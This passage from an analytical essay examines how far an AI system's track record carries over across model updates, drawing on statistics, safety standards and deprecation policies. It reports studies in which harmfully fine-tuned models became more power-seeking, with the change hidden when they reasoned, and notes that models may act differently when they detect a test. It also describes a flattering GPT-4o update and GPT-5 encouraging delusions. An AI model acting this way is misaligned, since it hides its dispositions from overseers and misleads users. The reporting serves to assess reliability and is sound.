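The last step was to state the resolution, which is the smallest change that a test will detect 80% of the time. This is about 2.8 standard errors, where the standard error is the typical size of chance variation in the result. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84, for the 80% chance of detection. The resolution was about 3 percentage points for Qwen with reasoning switched on, and between 6.5 and 11 points for Llama and for Qwen without reasoning. Detecting a change half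 as large takes four times as many questions, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions.

A finding of no drift is more informative when it is reported with the size of change the test could have missed. Otherwise, it could mean either that the model stayed the same or that the test was too small to tell. In one comparison where Kaplan found no drift, the data were compatible with a change of at most 3 points in either direction.

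The same formula shows that the official can learn little from a small sample. Suppose a specialist checks 50 recommendations before an update and finds one mistake, an error rate of 2%. If she checks another 50 afterwards, she would have a good chance of noticing a rise only if the true error rate had reached nearly 20%. To detect a rise from 2% to 4%, she would have to check more than 1,100 recommendations from each period. Giving both versions the same applications would reduce these numbers, but this is possible only if the old version is still available.

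By this standard, GPT-4's handling of primes clearly changed. Kaplan notes that Chen and colleagues measured how often a version gave a different answer when asked again, and found rates of 2.8% and 7.0%. The 33-point fall in accuracy is far larger than either. Liu's study had no comparable check in June. Running the experiment through two services on the same day would have shown whether the zeros came from GPT-4o or from the intermediary.

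With Kaplan's instrument, readings of the same unmodified model varied by up to about 3 points between servers, so a small apparent drift may come from the hardware. Its questions also looked like tests, and a model may behave differently when it notices one. An average can also hide a change. In a preliminary run in Huang's study, which covered seven kinds of behaviour, harmful training had no detectable effect on the overall score, but acceptable answers about resources and influence fell by about 18 points.

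### A change that reasoning hides

Qwen can answer directly or reason in writing first, and Kaplan tested the same trained copies both ways. The table gives the fall in acceptable answers to the questions about resources and influence, compared with the copy trained only on correct medical advice.

| Share of harmful advice in training | Fall with reasoning (percentage points) | Fall without reasoning (percentage points) |
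|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | 4.7 |
| 50% | 0.9 | 15.0 |
| 75% | 1.2 | 30.4 |
| 90% | 8.7 | 36.1 |
| 100% | 12.1 | 42.9 |

The copy trained on 75% harmful advice seemed unaffected with reasoning switched on, but with reasoning off, the same weights gave acceptable answers 30 percentage points less often. On new medical questions, this copy gave harmful answers 2% of the time with reasoning and 42% without. Llama, which doesn't reason before answering, also showed large falls.

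Kaplan also measured the models' internal activity with a published method that tracks traits such as power-seeking. In the 75% copy of Qwen, this measurement had moved 71% of the way to its level in the fully harmful copy. Training had therefore changed the model's *disposition*, Kaplan's term for its stable tendencies to behave in certain ways, even though the change did not show in the answers it gave after reasoning. Kaplan took the measurements with reasoning switched off, before the model wrote anything, so they measure what it had learned from training and cannot predict its answers after reasoning.

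A small amount of reasoning hid most of the change. In a separate experiment, the 75% copy gave acceptable answers 21 points less often with no reasoning, but only 5 points less often after 256 tokens of reasoning (roughly a long paragraph). In most of these runs, Kaplan cut the model off before it had finished.

Kaplan checked whether the model was planning something harmful in its reasoning and then writing a harmless answer, and found this in fewer than 2% of replies. A more likely explanation is that the training examples contained no reasoning, so they mainly changed how the model answers when it responds directly. Reasoning may also give the developer's original safety training more influence over the answer. Replacing the reasoning with a row of dots also seemed to remove some of the effect, which fits the explanation about training examples better, though this result is less certain.

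These were small models that Kaplan altered on purpose, and nobody has shown that a provider's update had a hidden effect of this kind. It is unknown whether reasoning hides such changes as well in larger models. Still, the result shows how a good record can depend on a setting that users rarely think about. If the official's system built its record with reasoning on, and the provider later shortens the reasoning to save money, the system may start giving answers that nobody could have predicted from the record. Sonnet 4.6 stopped reasoning at its low setting sometime between June and August, with no change of name.

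### Evidence of stability

A system's behaviour also often stays the same. Huang asked three models the same questions on two occasions. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same answer in 97.5% of nearly 3,000 cases after four weeks, and Sonnet 4.5 did so in 98.8% of more than 5,000 cases after two weeks.

GPT-5.6 Luna's answers varied because it answers more randomly than the other two models, not because it drifted. It gave the same answer in only 85.6% of cases after three to 14 days, but the individual changes cancelled out, and its average position on the dilemmas moved by only 0.001 on a scale from −1 to 1. Its answers also agreed slightly more often after 14 days than after about three, whereas drift should reduce agreement over time. Luna is therefore stable enough for someone who needs the average of many answers, but not for an applicant whose grant depends on a single answer.

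A model's behaviour can also stay nearly the same when its input changes. Before each question to the unmodified Qwen, Kaplan placed 100 examples of harmful medical advice written as if Qwen had given it. The share of acceptable answers about resources and influence changed by less than one percentage point, and the model gave no harmful medical advice. But it left 55 of 790 test questions unanswered because it reached its token limit while still reasoning.

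Published cases cannot show how common drift is, because researchers who repeat a study and get the same result have little reason to write about it. Chauvin and colleagues chose which services to monitor before they knew which would change, so their results are more informative. At least 152 of their 189 services showed no detectable change over more than four months.

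## How much of an old record an updated system inherits

Suppose the official's system has run for a year without a failure when the supplier installs an update. He could restart the count from zero or keep adding to the year already recorded.

Some updates should leave at least part of a system's record intact. Otherwise, correcting a spelling mistake in the instructions would discard as much evidence as replacing the model. By the survival formula in "How much a run of good outcomes proves", a system with one failure-free year has an even chance of another, while a system with one failure-free day has a 1 in 366 chance of a failure-free year. A spelling correction cannot plausibly lower the chance that much. But some updates have reversed a model's usual answer to the same question (see "How much AI behaviour has changed between and within versions"), so the record cannot always carry over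 in full.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) notes that engineers often treat old evidence in one of these two ways, and it rejects both. The surer the official is that the update did not make the system worse, the more of the record he can keep.

### The no-worse-than assumption

Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, turn this idea into a calculation. A typical case is a nuclear power station that replaces its emergency shutdown software. The new software does the same job in the same plant, and engineers expect it to be better, but it has little or no record of its own.

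The *no-worse-than assumption* is the belief, held with a stated probability, that a changed system fails no more often than the one it replaces. An engineer who holds it with 90% probability allows a 10% chance that the changed system fails more often, but does not specify how much more often.

A full prior would have to give a probability for every combination of an old failure rate and a new one. Littlewood and colleagues avoid this with conservative Bayesian inference (see "How much a run of good outcomes proves"). In one of their examples the engineer makes only two statements:

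- She is 99% sure that the old system fails in at most one case in 1,000.
- She is 90% sure that the new system fails no more often than the old one.

The method considers every prior consistent with both statements, updates each on the new system's test results, and reports the highest resulting expected failure rate.

Before any tests, we can find this worst case by hand. The first statement has a 1% chance of being wrong and the second a 10% chance, so both are true with a probability of at least 89%. Even when both are true, the old system may fail in exactly one case in 1,000 and the new one may be no better. In the other 11%, nothing the engineer has said prevents the new system from failing every time. The expected failure rate is then

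0.89 × 0.001 + 0.11 × 1 ≈ 0.111

An excellent old record and 90% confidence in the new system still allow an expected failure rate as high as 11%. Testing quickly lowers this limit, because a system that always fails cannot pass a single test. After ten tests without a failure, the worst case is a system that fails often enough to raise the expected failure rate but still has a reasonable chance of passing all ten.

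| Failure-free tests of the new system | Failure rate of the bad system in the worst case | Worst-case expected failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 11.1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.51% |
| 1,000 | 0.2% | 0.104% |
| 10,000 | 0.11% | 0.1% |

The strength of the belief matters most before testing. If the engineer is only 50% sure that the new system is no worse, the same formula gives a worst case of 51% with no tests, but only about 0.13% after 1,000 tests. The official could gain a lot by checking even a few dozen of the new version's recommendations. But he should not expect results as good as those in the table, because he would need about 4,600 failure-free cases to be 99% confident that the old system failed in at most one case in 1,000.

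The expected rate also never falls below 0.1%, however many tests the new system passes. The engineer said that the old rate was at most 0.1%, so it could be exactly 0.1%, and the new system may be no better. She can get below this limit if she has grounds to think the old system might have no faults. If she gives that a 50% probability, the worst case after 10,000 tests falls to 0.0037%, but few people could justify such a belief about a language model.

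Littlewood and colleagues also warn against using beliefs about the old system's failure rate as the prior for the new one, even when an engineer is certain that the new system is no worse. Before any testing, this prior does give the worst case. But the new system could also be mediocre where the old one was terrible, and a mediocre system is more likely to pass the tests. That possibility keeps the expected failure rate higher for longer. In one of their examples, the worst-case rate after 100,000 failure-free tests is about 0.0026%, three times the rate given by reusing the old beliefs.

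The method gives no way to determine how strongly to believe that a change was harmless. Littlewood and colleagues suggest some possible grounds, such as a repaired fault or an added safety check, but each can mislead because a component that is more reliable by its own specification can make the whole system worse if the specification misdescribes what the system needs. Littlewood and colleagues know of no case where anyone has quantified this belief in practice, and they chose the numbers in their examples arbitrarily.

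The official would have a fairly good reason for confidence if the supplier had only added a check for charities that have closed, but a weaker one if the supplier had replaced the model.

### Changing the season instead of the system

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues apply the same approach to a self-driving car. Their example keeps the car's system fixed and changes the driving conditions, so it does not measure how much evidence still applies after a software update. They leave cases where both the system and the conditions change to future work.

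The car has driven in a city through autumn and winter and will now drive there in spring and summer. Because difficult scenarios make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, the assessor is 90% sure that the car fails no more often in summer than in winter. She is also 80% sure, for each season separately, that it fails in at most one scenario in 10,000. She wants to show that in summer it fails in at most one in 1,000.

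According to Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios are worth about 120 summer ones. They put worst-case confidence after 200 failure-free summer scenarios at 0.844 with no winter record, and at about 0.899 with 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios. The gain levels off because more winter driving cannot remove the doubt about whether summer is worse.

Even this gain may be overstated. Suppose the assessor gives an 80% probability to a summer failure rate of exactly one in 10,000, and 20% to a rate just above one in 1,000. These probabilities fit the stated assumptions, but after 200 failure-free summer scenarios her confidence is only 0.827, below the supposed minimum of 0.844. The 1,000 winter scenarios may raise it only to 0.847, depending on how she relates the two seasons' failure rates.

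The official should not use eight to one as a general exchange rate, since it depends on the beliefs in this example. His belief would also have a different basis, because the assessor can count rainy days and dark hours in both seasons, while the official has no similar count for comparing two versions of a model. Even the assessor's count is not enough, since a car that has trouble with cyclists could do worse in summer, when more of them are on the road.

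Littlewood and colleagues mention a failure of this kind of reasoning. Engineers reused Ariane 4's inertial platform, which tracks a rocket's motion, in Ariane 5, believing that the new rocket would place no greater demands on it. They were wrong, and the first Ariane 5 was lost soon after launch in 1996.

### The developer's record

The official may also trust an update because the company's earlier updates turned out well. This is a separate argument because it does not depend on the old version's failure rate. Each release counts as a single case, as in the section "Which system a record belongs to".

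Suppose that every release succeeds with the same unknown probability p, independently of the others, and that all values of p are equally likely at the start. After n successes in a row, the weight of each value is proportional to pⁿ. The expected chance that the next release succeeds is the average of p under these weights, with both integrals running from 0 to 1:

∫ p × pⁿ dp ÷ ∫ pⁿ dp = (n + 1)/(n + 2)

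Ten successful releases therefore give 11/12, or about 92%. If one of the ten had failed, the figure would be 10/12, or 83%. To reach 99%, a company needs 98 successes in a row. At deepseek-chat's pace of ten releases in nineteen months, that would take more than 15 years.

The answer depends on what counts as a success. If a success is a release that was no worse than its predecessor, the official can use 11/12 as the probability in his no-worse-than assumption, which is close to the 90% in both examples above. This requires someone to have compared each release with the one before it. If success only means that customers kept paying, ten successes are much weaker evidence of the quality of grant recommendations. As with single recommendations, the official also has to leave out releases that are too recent to judge.

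Littlewood and Strigini think the assumptions behind the formula are probably optimistic, especially the one that past and future products are similar. One AI release may change a line of instructions and the next may replace the model. A company that has made nine small changes safely has given little evidence about how it will handle a large one. Successive releases may also share training data and code, so the same hidden fault may affect all of them, and ten successes are then weaker evidence than ten independent trials. But a company can also learn from a bad release, in which case the formula may be too pessimistic about the next one.

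The official can combine a developer's good record with a long test of the new version that produces no failures. Littlewood and Strigini find that the two together justify more confidence than either alone, though not dramatically more.

### How a better average can hide new failures

An update can lower a system's overall failure rate and still make it worse for some of the people it affects.

Suppose the ministry receives 900 applications from village halls and 100 from research laboratories. The old version gets 2% of each group wrong, which makes 20 errors. The new version gets 1% of the village halls and 6% of the laboratories wrong, which makes 15. The no-worse-than assumption is true overall, but a laboratory is now three times as likely to receive a wrong recommendation.

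An update can also change the kind of error a system makes. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a safety monitor that either allows a self-driving car's planned move or intervenes. The monitor can brake needlessly or fail to brake when it should. An update that replaced four needless stops with two failures to brake for a danger would halve the number of errors but make the car more dangerous.

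Salako and Muhammad show that logs recording only whether the monitor failed can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors try to be cautious. They suggest that each log entry should, in principle, include the software version and the driving conditions.

The official could likewise keep separate counts for each kind of applicant and each kind of error, but each count would then be small. If he divides 300 failure-free cases equally among ten kinds of applicant, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 10% for each kind, compared with 1% for all of them together. He may have to accept the higher bound for the groups in which a mistake would do most harm, because he can learn little about them from the overall rate. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much a bad repair can increase a system's failure rate.

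### Proven in use

Safety engineers had to decide how far to trust old evidence long before language models existed. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, normally requires developers to follow prescribed methods. Analog Devices' *The Math Behind Proven in Use* explains that the standard also has a "proven in use" route for products that weren't developed to it but have extensive operating experience. ISO 26262, the corresponding standard for road vehicles, has a similar route.

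This requires a lot of evidence. Cristal Standards (2026) lists enough units in service, commonly at least 100, and from one million to more than 100 million operating hours, depending on the safety target. The past conditions must also be comparable with the intended ones, and the history must be traceable. A hundred units running day and night would reach a million hours in just over a year, but would need 114 years to reach 100 million.

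Even when a system has a good history, its developers must still calculate the rate of dangerous random hardware failures and meet the rules for how the system behaves when it detects a fault, according to Omron's *Can An E/E/PE Safety-Related System Contain Hardware And/Or Software*.

A long history can also contain less evidence than it seems to. *Proposed rewrite of IEC 61508 "proven in use" assessment conditions for SW* (Loebl, 2013) describes a study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A company wanted to use its software in new reactors because the software had run for four or five decades without a failure, and Loebl had to find grounds for accepting or rejecting this claim. If the record were 40 years at a single installation, the rule of three would only rule out a failure rate above about one in 13 years. Many installations would provide more evidence, but a new reactor might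 still make different demands on the software.

Some changes let a product keep nearly all of its record. If a manufacturer replaces a chip, engineers may be able to show that the new chip behaves exactly like the old one for every instruction the software uses. The record then carries over because the relevant behaviour has not changed. A supplier cannot make this argument for a retrained language model, because the purpose of retraining is to change some of its answers. A supplier that points a model alias to a new version without recording the date would also struggle to meet the traceability requirement.

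Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues add that proven-in-use rules set conditions for using an old record but do not specify how much weight an assessor should give it when she combines it with new evidence. The rules have no equivalent of the researchers' exchange rate between winter and summer driving.

### Changes that a regulator approves in advance

Other rules compare the new product with the old one. Littlewood and colleagues give two examples. French railway law requires that a change keep safety at least as high as before. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a simplified procedure for medical devices that are substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Both rules are informal versions of the no-worse-than assumption.

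For medical AI, the FDA also allows a manufacturer to get future changes approved in advance. Its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that the manufacturer describe the changes it intends to make, explain how it will develop, validate and introduce them, and assess their likely impact. The FDA reviews this plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the planned changes without another application. Changes outside the plan still need FDA review (Jha, *Understanding the FDA's New PCCP Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software*).

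Proven-in-use rules rely on a product's past performance, whereas a change plan sets out in advance how the manufacturer must test the next version. An updated device can therefore go on sale without a new application, but it must still undergo those tests, however well its predecessor performed. This is a sensible compromise between discarding the old record and keeping all of it, provided that the manufacturer knows in advance what it will change. A company can describe a plan to retrain a skin-lesion program on more photographs, but if its device relies on another firm's general-purpose language model, it may not know what that firm will change next, or why.

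The rules also limit how far products can move away from what the FDA reviewed. According to Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, a company that seeks clearance for a new device by comparing it with an older one must use the older device as it was before any changes under that older device's plan, unless the FDA has since cleared a later version.

A fixed point of comparison matters because small losses add up. Suppose each of ten updates makes a system one percentage point less accurate, which is too little for the supplier's test to detect. Every version passes a comparison with the one before it, but the last is ten points worse than the original. Confidence also shrinks with each update. If each of ten updates independently has a 90% chance of being no worse than the version it replaced, the chance that none of them made the system worse is about 35%.

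The FDA has not yet settled how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper asking for views on testing these devices before sale and monitoring them afterwards (FDA, 2026). The paper warned that the devices may bring risks that other medical software does not. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the FDA received more than 500 comments, with widely differing advice.

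For models from other firms, the paper proposes that the developers could voluntarily give the FDA information, which the agency would keep confidential, according to Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA’s approach to generative AI* (2026). This would help the FDA only while the information matched the model in use, and it would not tell doctors that a model had changed.

### Whether choosing between versions counts as selection

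A defender of the substitution argument could reply that updates make AI systems more like traditions. Developers try many versions, keep those that do better and drop the rest, as villages did more slowly with recipes.

This is selection, but it favours whatever the developer measures. For example, the flattering GPT-4o update did well in OpenAI's evaluations. Developers also have reasons to prefer versions that are cheaper or faster to run. None of this selects for good grant recommendations unless somebody tells the developer how the grants turned out.

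The people who choose what to keep are also different. Cooks eat what they prepare, but a few companies choose between model versions for everyone who uses them, and a bad choice hurts those companies mainly through lost customers. Customers also select when they switch suppliers, but they can respond only to the failures they notice.

Speed is the strongest part of the reply, but it helps only with outcomes that appear quickly. Littlewood and Strigini accept that a series of small improvements could make an ordinary product highly reliable, provided that each version stays in operation long enough to build a convincing record and the effect of each part on the whole is simple and well understood. At deepseek-chat's pace, a company would replace a version long before anyone discovered its first bad grant, so the results would come too late to affect whether it kept that version. Releasing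 versions more often would not help, because the projects would still take two years.

The second condition is also hard to meet, since retraining can alter any of a model's answers. Littlewood and Strigini cite evidence that even in ordinary software, some large systems eventually reach a point where another repair is as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it.

Choosing the best performer can also exaggerate progress, because its score may be partly luck. If a developer tests ten versions on 300 cases each, and all ten have a true failure rate of 5%, the best of them will typically show a failure rate of about 3%. Testing the chosen version again on new cases would correct the error.

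In some ways, though, developers can select better than villages could. They can test the old and new versions on the same questions, whereas no cook could test two recipes over the same twenty years of meals. They can also undo a mistake quickly, as OpenAI did when it restored the previous GPT-4o in about a day. For errors that users notice within days, such as broken code or flattery, choosing between versions may achieve in months what took traditions generations. It could do the same for grants, though only as fast as projects finish, if ministries reported the results of each version's recommendations and the supplier used them to decide which version to keep.

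## What must stay fixed for trust to accumulate

A version of an AI system can earn a track record that people can still use only if it stays in service until enough of its answers have turned out well or badly. People also need to know which answers came from that version.

### How long a version must last

Suppose a customer needs n cases to support a claim about a version, and r cases arrive each day from the day the version enters service. Collecting them takes n/r days, and the outcome of the last one appears d days later. If the version stays in service for S days, it can earn its own record in time only if

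S > n/r + d

Whatever remains of S after that is the time in which customers can use the version with its record behind it.

For example, a power company uses a system every evening to forecast the next day's demand for electricity. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the forecasts are badly wrong, the company needs 300 cases without a failure. With one forecast a day and each result known a day later, that takes 301 days. A clinic wants the same assurance about a system that recommends treatments, but takes two years to find out whether a treatment worked. With ten patients a day, it collects 300 cases in 30 days and then waits another 730 days for the last results, for a total of 760 days.

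The table applies both requirements to seven versions, using dates from Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, OpenAI and Google. For the Claude and GPT models, it counts from the date in the snapshot's name. The two OpenAI shutdowns and the end of Gemini 4 Argon are still to come. Requests to Gemini 4 Argon will go to another model from 15 December, according to *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* from Releasebot, which collects companies' announcements.

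| Version | Days in service | Days left after the forecasting record | Days left after the medical record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 56 | None | None |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 63 | None | None |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 365 | 64 | None |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 427 | 126 | None |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 491 | 190 | None |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 774 | 473 | 14 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 891 | 590 | 131 |

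The power company's main problem is that it has too few cases. If it pooled its results with nine similar companies, and their failures were independent, it would need only 31 days to collect enough, and even Gemini 3.7 Flash would then have 25 days of use left. Pooling would not speed things up for the clinic, which would have to wait two years for results even if it treated a million patients on the first day. Only two of the seven versions last long enough for the clinic, and if it spent the first five months on installation, it would be too late for both. If it used the GPT-4o snapshot steadily from the first day to the last, it would see the results of only 18% of its treatments before the shutdown.

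No version lasts nearly long enough to be judged on an outcome that takes thirty years. Suppose a government asks an AI system how to design its nursery schools so that the children earn more in their thirties. The GPT-4o snapshot would have to last 12 times as long as it will. If every version lasted as long as GPT-5, the government would be using its 23rd version when the first results arrived.

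Providers could keep versions in service for longer. Anthropic retires models to make room for new ones, and acknowledges as one downside that researchers lose access for comparative studies. It has promised to preserve the weights and hopes to make past models available again. OpenAI may sell a customer dedicated capacity after a shutdown date. *Model lifecycle*, the policy of Amazon's cloud service AWS, allows for private arrangements between a customer and a model's developer. A ministry with enough money might therefore keep one version for years, and certainly can if the weights are public and it runs the model itself.

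A customer can check the condition in advance only if he knows roughly how long the version will last. For most of its active models, Anthropic gives a date before which it does not expect to retire them, and then at least 60 days' notice. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for most models, unless safety or compliance requires less. Google's promises have been looser. In September 2026 it announced that its Gemini 2.5 models were not deprecated and would stay available "until further notice". On 2 November it deprecated Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 1 December it redirected requests for that model to Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Releasebot.

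The record also depends on what happens after a model is retired. Requests to a retired Claude model fail, so the official in the ministry would have to choose a replacement. Requests to retired models on Google Cloud, a separate Google service, typically fail too. When requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro are rerouted, however, his software might keep working with answers from another model. Google announced the change, but a log that recorded only the requested model's name would not show it.

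### What to fix and what to record

A model's answers depend on the system around it as well as its weights, so keeping the weights fixed is not enough for trust to accumulate. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) argues that people should assess the whole *deployment policy*, the rules by which a system decides when to search for documents, consult its memory, call a larger model, verify a draft or refuse to answer. The paper notes that a system close to the limit of its computing capacity may shorten the text it reads or switch off a checking step. An application submitted in the rush before a deadline might therefore get less careful treatment than the same application submitted a week earlier.

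The official can hold some of these parts fixed, but can only record others.

| Part | What a customer can hold fixed | What to record with each answer |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A snapshot, until the provider retires it | The snapshot's name and the date |
| Instructions | His own text, but not the provider's | The exact text he sent |
| Filters | Usually little | Refusals and blocked requests |
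| Reasoning settings | The level he asks for | The level, and how much reasoning the model did |
| Search and memory | The documents, if he supplies them himself | Everything the model received |
| Conditions of use | Who may use the system, and for what | The kind of applicant, and what staff did with the answer |

If the official has recorded a change to the system, he can divide his results into those before and after it, but each part is shorter than the whole record. To build a longer record of one system, he needs it to stay the same.

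Providers can also withdraw settings, custom models and testing tools. In October 2026 Anthropic removed the temperature setting from the newest version of its developer service and advised customers to guide the model through instructions instead. A ministry that had paid OpenAI to train a model further on its past grants would lose that model when OpenAI shut down the model it was built on. OpenAI also scheduled its evaluation tool to shut down on 30 November 2026, so the official should keep his test questions and results in his own files.

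### Codes that change when a file changes

A *content hash* is a short code that a program calculates from the contents of a file. One common method, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into 64 characters. The same file always gives the same code, and changing a single digit among a model's billions of weights gives a completely different one. Two different files could in theory share a SHA-256 code, but nobody has found a pair that does.

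Replicate identifies each deployment by a content hash and keeps old versions available under their hashes. If the official noted the hash when he tested a system, he could request that version again later. Abraham and Bucknall found nothing equivalent at the other 15 companies they studied, and they take Replicate as evidence that the obstacle is not technical. A company could also publish the hash of secret weights without revealing the weights, and an auditor with access could then confirm that the tested file was the one in use.

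A hash covers only the contents of the file, so it would not change if the web pages that a system searches changed, or if the host added a filter outside the file. A customer who cannot download the file has to trust the host to run the version that the hash identifies. The hash also does not show how large a change is, because correcting a comma in the instructions alters it as much as replacing the model does. Separate hashes for the weights, instructions and filters would at least show which of them had changed.

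### When a change should lead to disclosure or a new test

Laws and codes of practice on AI often require action after a "material" or "substantial" change without clearly defining either term. Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers that are more definite.

A *capability trigger* requires the provider to repeat the full safety evaluation when a change moves a model's scores on standard tests past a threshold, markedly changes what it refuses to do, or gives it a new dangerous ability. This trigger would probably not have applied to the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users, because the update did well in OpenAI's standard tests. It also might not apply to a series of small losses, unless the provider compared every version with the same baseline.

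Under a *drift trigger*, the provider must update its documentation when answers to a large fixed set of questions shift by more than a calibrated amount. This might have caught the flattery, but only if some of the questions invited it. Abraham and Bucknall admit that providers may learn to keep answers steady on the test questions while behaviour changes elsewhere. They suggest changing the questions regularly or giving trusted outsiders a secret set. Secret questions seem better for tracking a version over years, because changing the questions makes old and new results harder to compare.

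The third, a *component trigger*, requires no measurement. A provider must log, within a fixed period, any change to instructions, filters, search, routing, tools, reasoning budgets or the way text is split into tokens. The official would learn that something had changed, but not whether it affected him. The log could also be wrong if the provider didn't know what its change actually did. In March 2026, Anthropic would have recorded that Claude Code deleted old reasoning from idle sessions once, when a bug was actually causing it to do so at every turn.

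The list of components does not mention the weights or their numerical precision, so a provider could change either without telling anyone, as long as the effects stayed below the first two thresholds. Adding both to the list would close this gap.

Outsiders also need permission to check, and many providers' terms could deny it. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under a clause about competing products. Press reports mentioned benchmarking among the concerns. Abraham and Bucknall therefore recommend legal protection for people who test models in good faith for research, auditing or public oversight, provided they publish their methods and notify the provider. Abraham and Bucknall expect providers to resist the triggers because of the cost and the exposure to audits. They also call their thresholds illustrative, which leaves open the hardest decision, how much change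 is too much.

### Tests on the customer's side

Chishti and colleagues have the customer decide whether to accept a new version of the system. The customer first writes a *production contract*, a list of things the system must do, with a measurable threshold for each. The customer then groups test questions by the kind of harm a failure would cause and scores the new version on each group separately. A *compatibility gate* compares the scores with the contract and holds back the new version for review if any group falls short. The customer can then reword the instructions, change how staff use the system or switch to a fallback.

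In their example, a company uses a model to write software. Code that works with databases must pass more than 95% of its tests, structured data must be in the right format every time, and security checks must find no violations. Separate scores matter because a new version can get worse at some tasks and not others. In Chishti and colleagues' trial with Claude models, code for databases and logins stayed stable, but newer models failed some data-formatting tasks that older ones had handled.

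The official's contract might require a new version to give the right answer on 95 of 100 old applications whose projects have finished, and to explain every rejection in plain language. He could run this test in an afternoon.

The gate works only if he can refuse the update. A snapshot lets him do so until its retirement date. If the provider instead changes the system without changing its name, the new version will be in use before he has tested it, and he will find out only if he repeats the tests regularly.

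Perfect scores on small tests also prove little. If a system commits no violations on a group of 20 security questions, its true violation rate could still be 14%. Strict thresholds, on the other hand, can cause false alarms. If each of ten groups has a 5% chance of failing by chance alone, an unchanged system will fail at least one of them 40% of the time. Chishti and colleagues set their thresholds by intuition and wrote their questions by hand, and they acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to show that such a set of questions covers what matters. A gate also cannot detect a new kind of harm that takes two years to appear.

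### The case against freezing

Keeping a version fixed also keeps its faults. Devoted users of GPT-4o campaigned against its retirement. According to VentureBeat, one critic saw the campaign as evidence that the model had become so good at pleasing people that they defended it. A charity that had insisted on the August 2025 version of GPT-5 would have kept a model that encouraged delusions and missed what was probably a large improvement by October.

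Security suffers in a similar way. An attacker has as much time to study a fixed system as a tester does. Once he finds a wording that gets past the filters, it will keep working until somebody changes the filters, so a rule that forbids all changes for two years would let him keep using it until the two years are over.

Waiting also leads to more mistakes when a better system exists. Suppose the official's version makes mistakes in 5% of cases, a new one would make them in 3%, and he handles 300 applications a month. If he spends two years building up the old version's record before he switches, he makes 144 more mistakes than if he had switched at once. He does not know in advance that the new version is better, and he cannot learn this from the old version's record.

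Finally, a fixed model goes out of date. Its training data won't include a charity that opened or a law that changed after training ended. Abbas and colleagues give the example of a medical assistant that runs entirely inside a hospital. This protects patients' privacy, but the assistant can be dangerous if its evidence is out of date. They recommend keeping facts that change in documents that the model looks up. The official can then issue dated updates to the list of charities without changing the weights. But the documents become part of the system, and they can be outdated, wrong or planted by someone who wants a grant.

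These objections are much weaker against freezing most of a system for a stated period than against freezing all of it. A provider could keep the weights and main instructions fixed for two years and still repair filters immediately, recording the date of each repair. The official would have to judge whether a repair was small enough for the earlier record to remain useful (see "How much of an old record an updated system inherits").

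### Running two versions side by side

A customer can avoid a sudden switch by giving the same cases to the old and new versions for a while. OpenAI advises customers to do this with representative requests before they switch.

Where the two versions agree, they are either both right or both wrong, so these cases don't affect which one makes fewer mistakes. Suppose the official gives both versions the same 1,000 applications and they agree on 950. A specialist needs to read only the other 50. If she sides with the new version 35 times and the old one 15 times, the new version made 20 fewer mistakes, an improvement of two percentage points. If the versions were equally good, a split this uneven would occur less than once in 100 such tests. Reading 50 applications is far less work than checking more than 1,000 recommendations from each version separately. But it doesn't show how many mistakes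 the versions share, so the official still needs to check a random sample of the cases on which they agree.

If he prefers results to a specialist's opinion, he could fund a random half of the disputed applications and see in two years which version had judged them better, though both versions may be gone by then.

The time available for such a comparison can be short. Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash and 36 days later announced in its changelog that requests for 3.7 Flash now went to the new model. Anthropic's 60 days of notice would give the official about 600 applications to compare, and OpenAI's six months would give about 1,800. Customers can't always keep the old version as a spare, either. Once AWS has scheduled a model for retirement, existing customers may lose access if they don't use it for 15 days.

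### Answers that outlast the system

For some questions, the answer can stay fixed instead of the system. Suppose a hospital asks an AI model for a rule that sets the dose of a drug from a patient's weight, age and kidney function. A doctor writes the rule down, and an ethics committee approves a trial of it. If the provider retires the model three months later, the trial continues, because the written rule sets the patients' doses.

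The condition at the start of this section then applies to the rule, which no provider can retire. Doctors can follow patients for thirty years, other hospitals can try different cut-offs, and everyone can keep the versions that work best. As with the manioc method, nobody may be able to explain why one cut-off works better than another. The rule could still acquire its own selection history, even if the model that proposed it had a poor record.

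That history would provide little evidence about the model. If the rule works for thirty years, the model has one confirmed success, and its next rule needs its own trial. The same is true of a recipe, building method or computer program that an AI system writes once and people then use unchanged.

Many questions, such as how much electricity people will use tomorrow or what illness a patient has, need a new answer each time they are asked. For these, people have to trust the process that produces the answers, and that process must last long enough to build a track record.

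Some tasks can move from one kind to the other. The official could ask his system for a scoring sheet with twelve questions, which his staff would apply to every application for the next ten years. But the sheet would not work for an application unlike any that its author foresaw, and applicants would learn to write what scores well. The practice could also change while the text stayed fixed, because busy staff might skip questions, much as the women of Bandundu cut short the soaking.

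### Whether people keep what a machine discovers

A written rule can have a long history only if people keep using it. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people would learn a machine's strategy and pass it on after the machine was gone.

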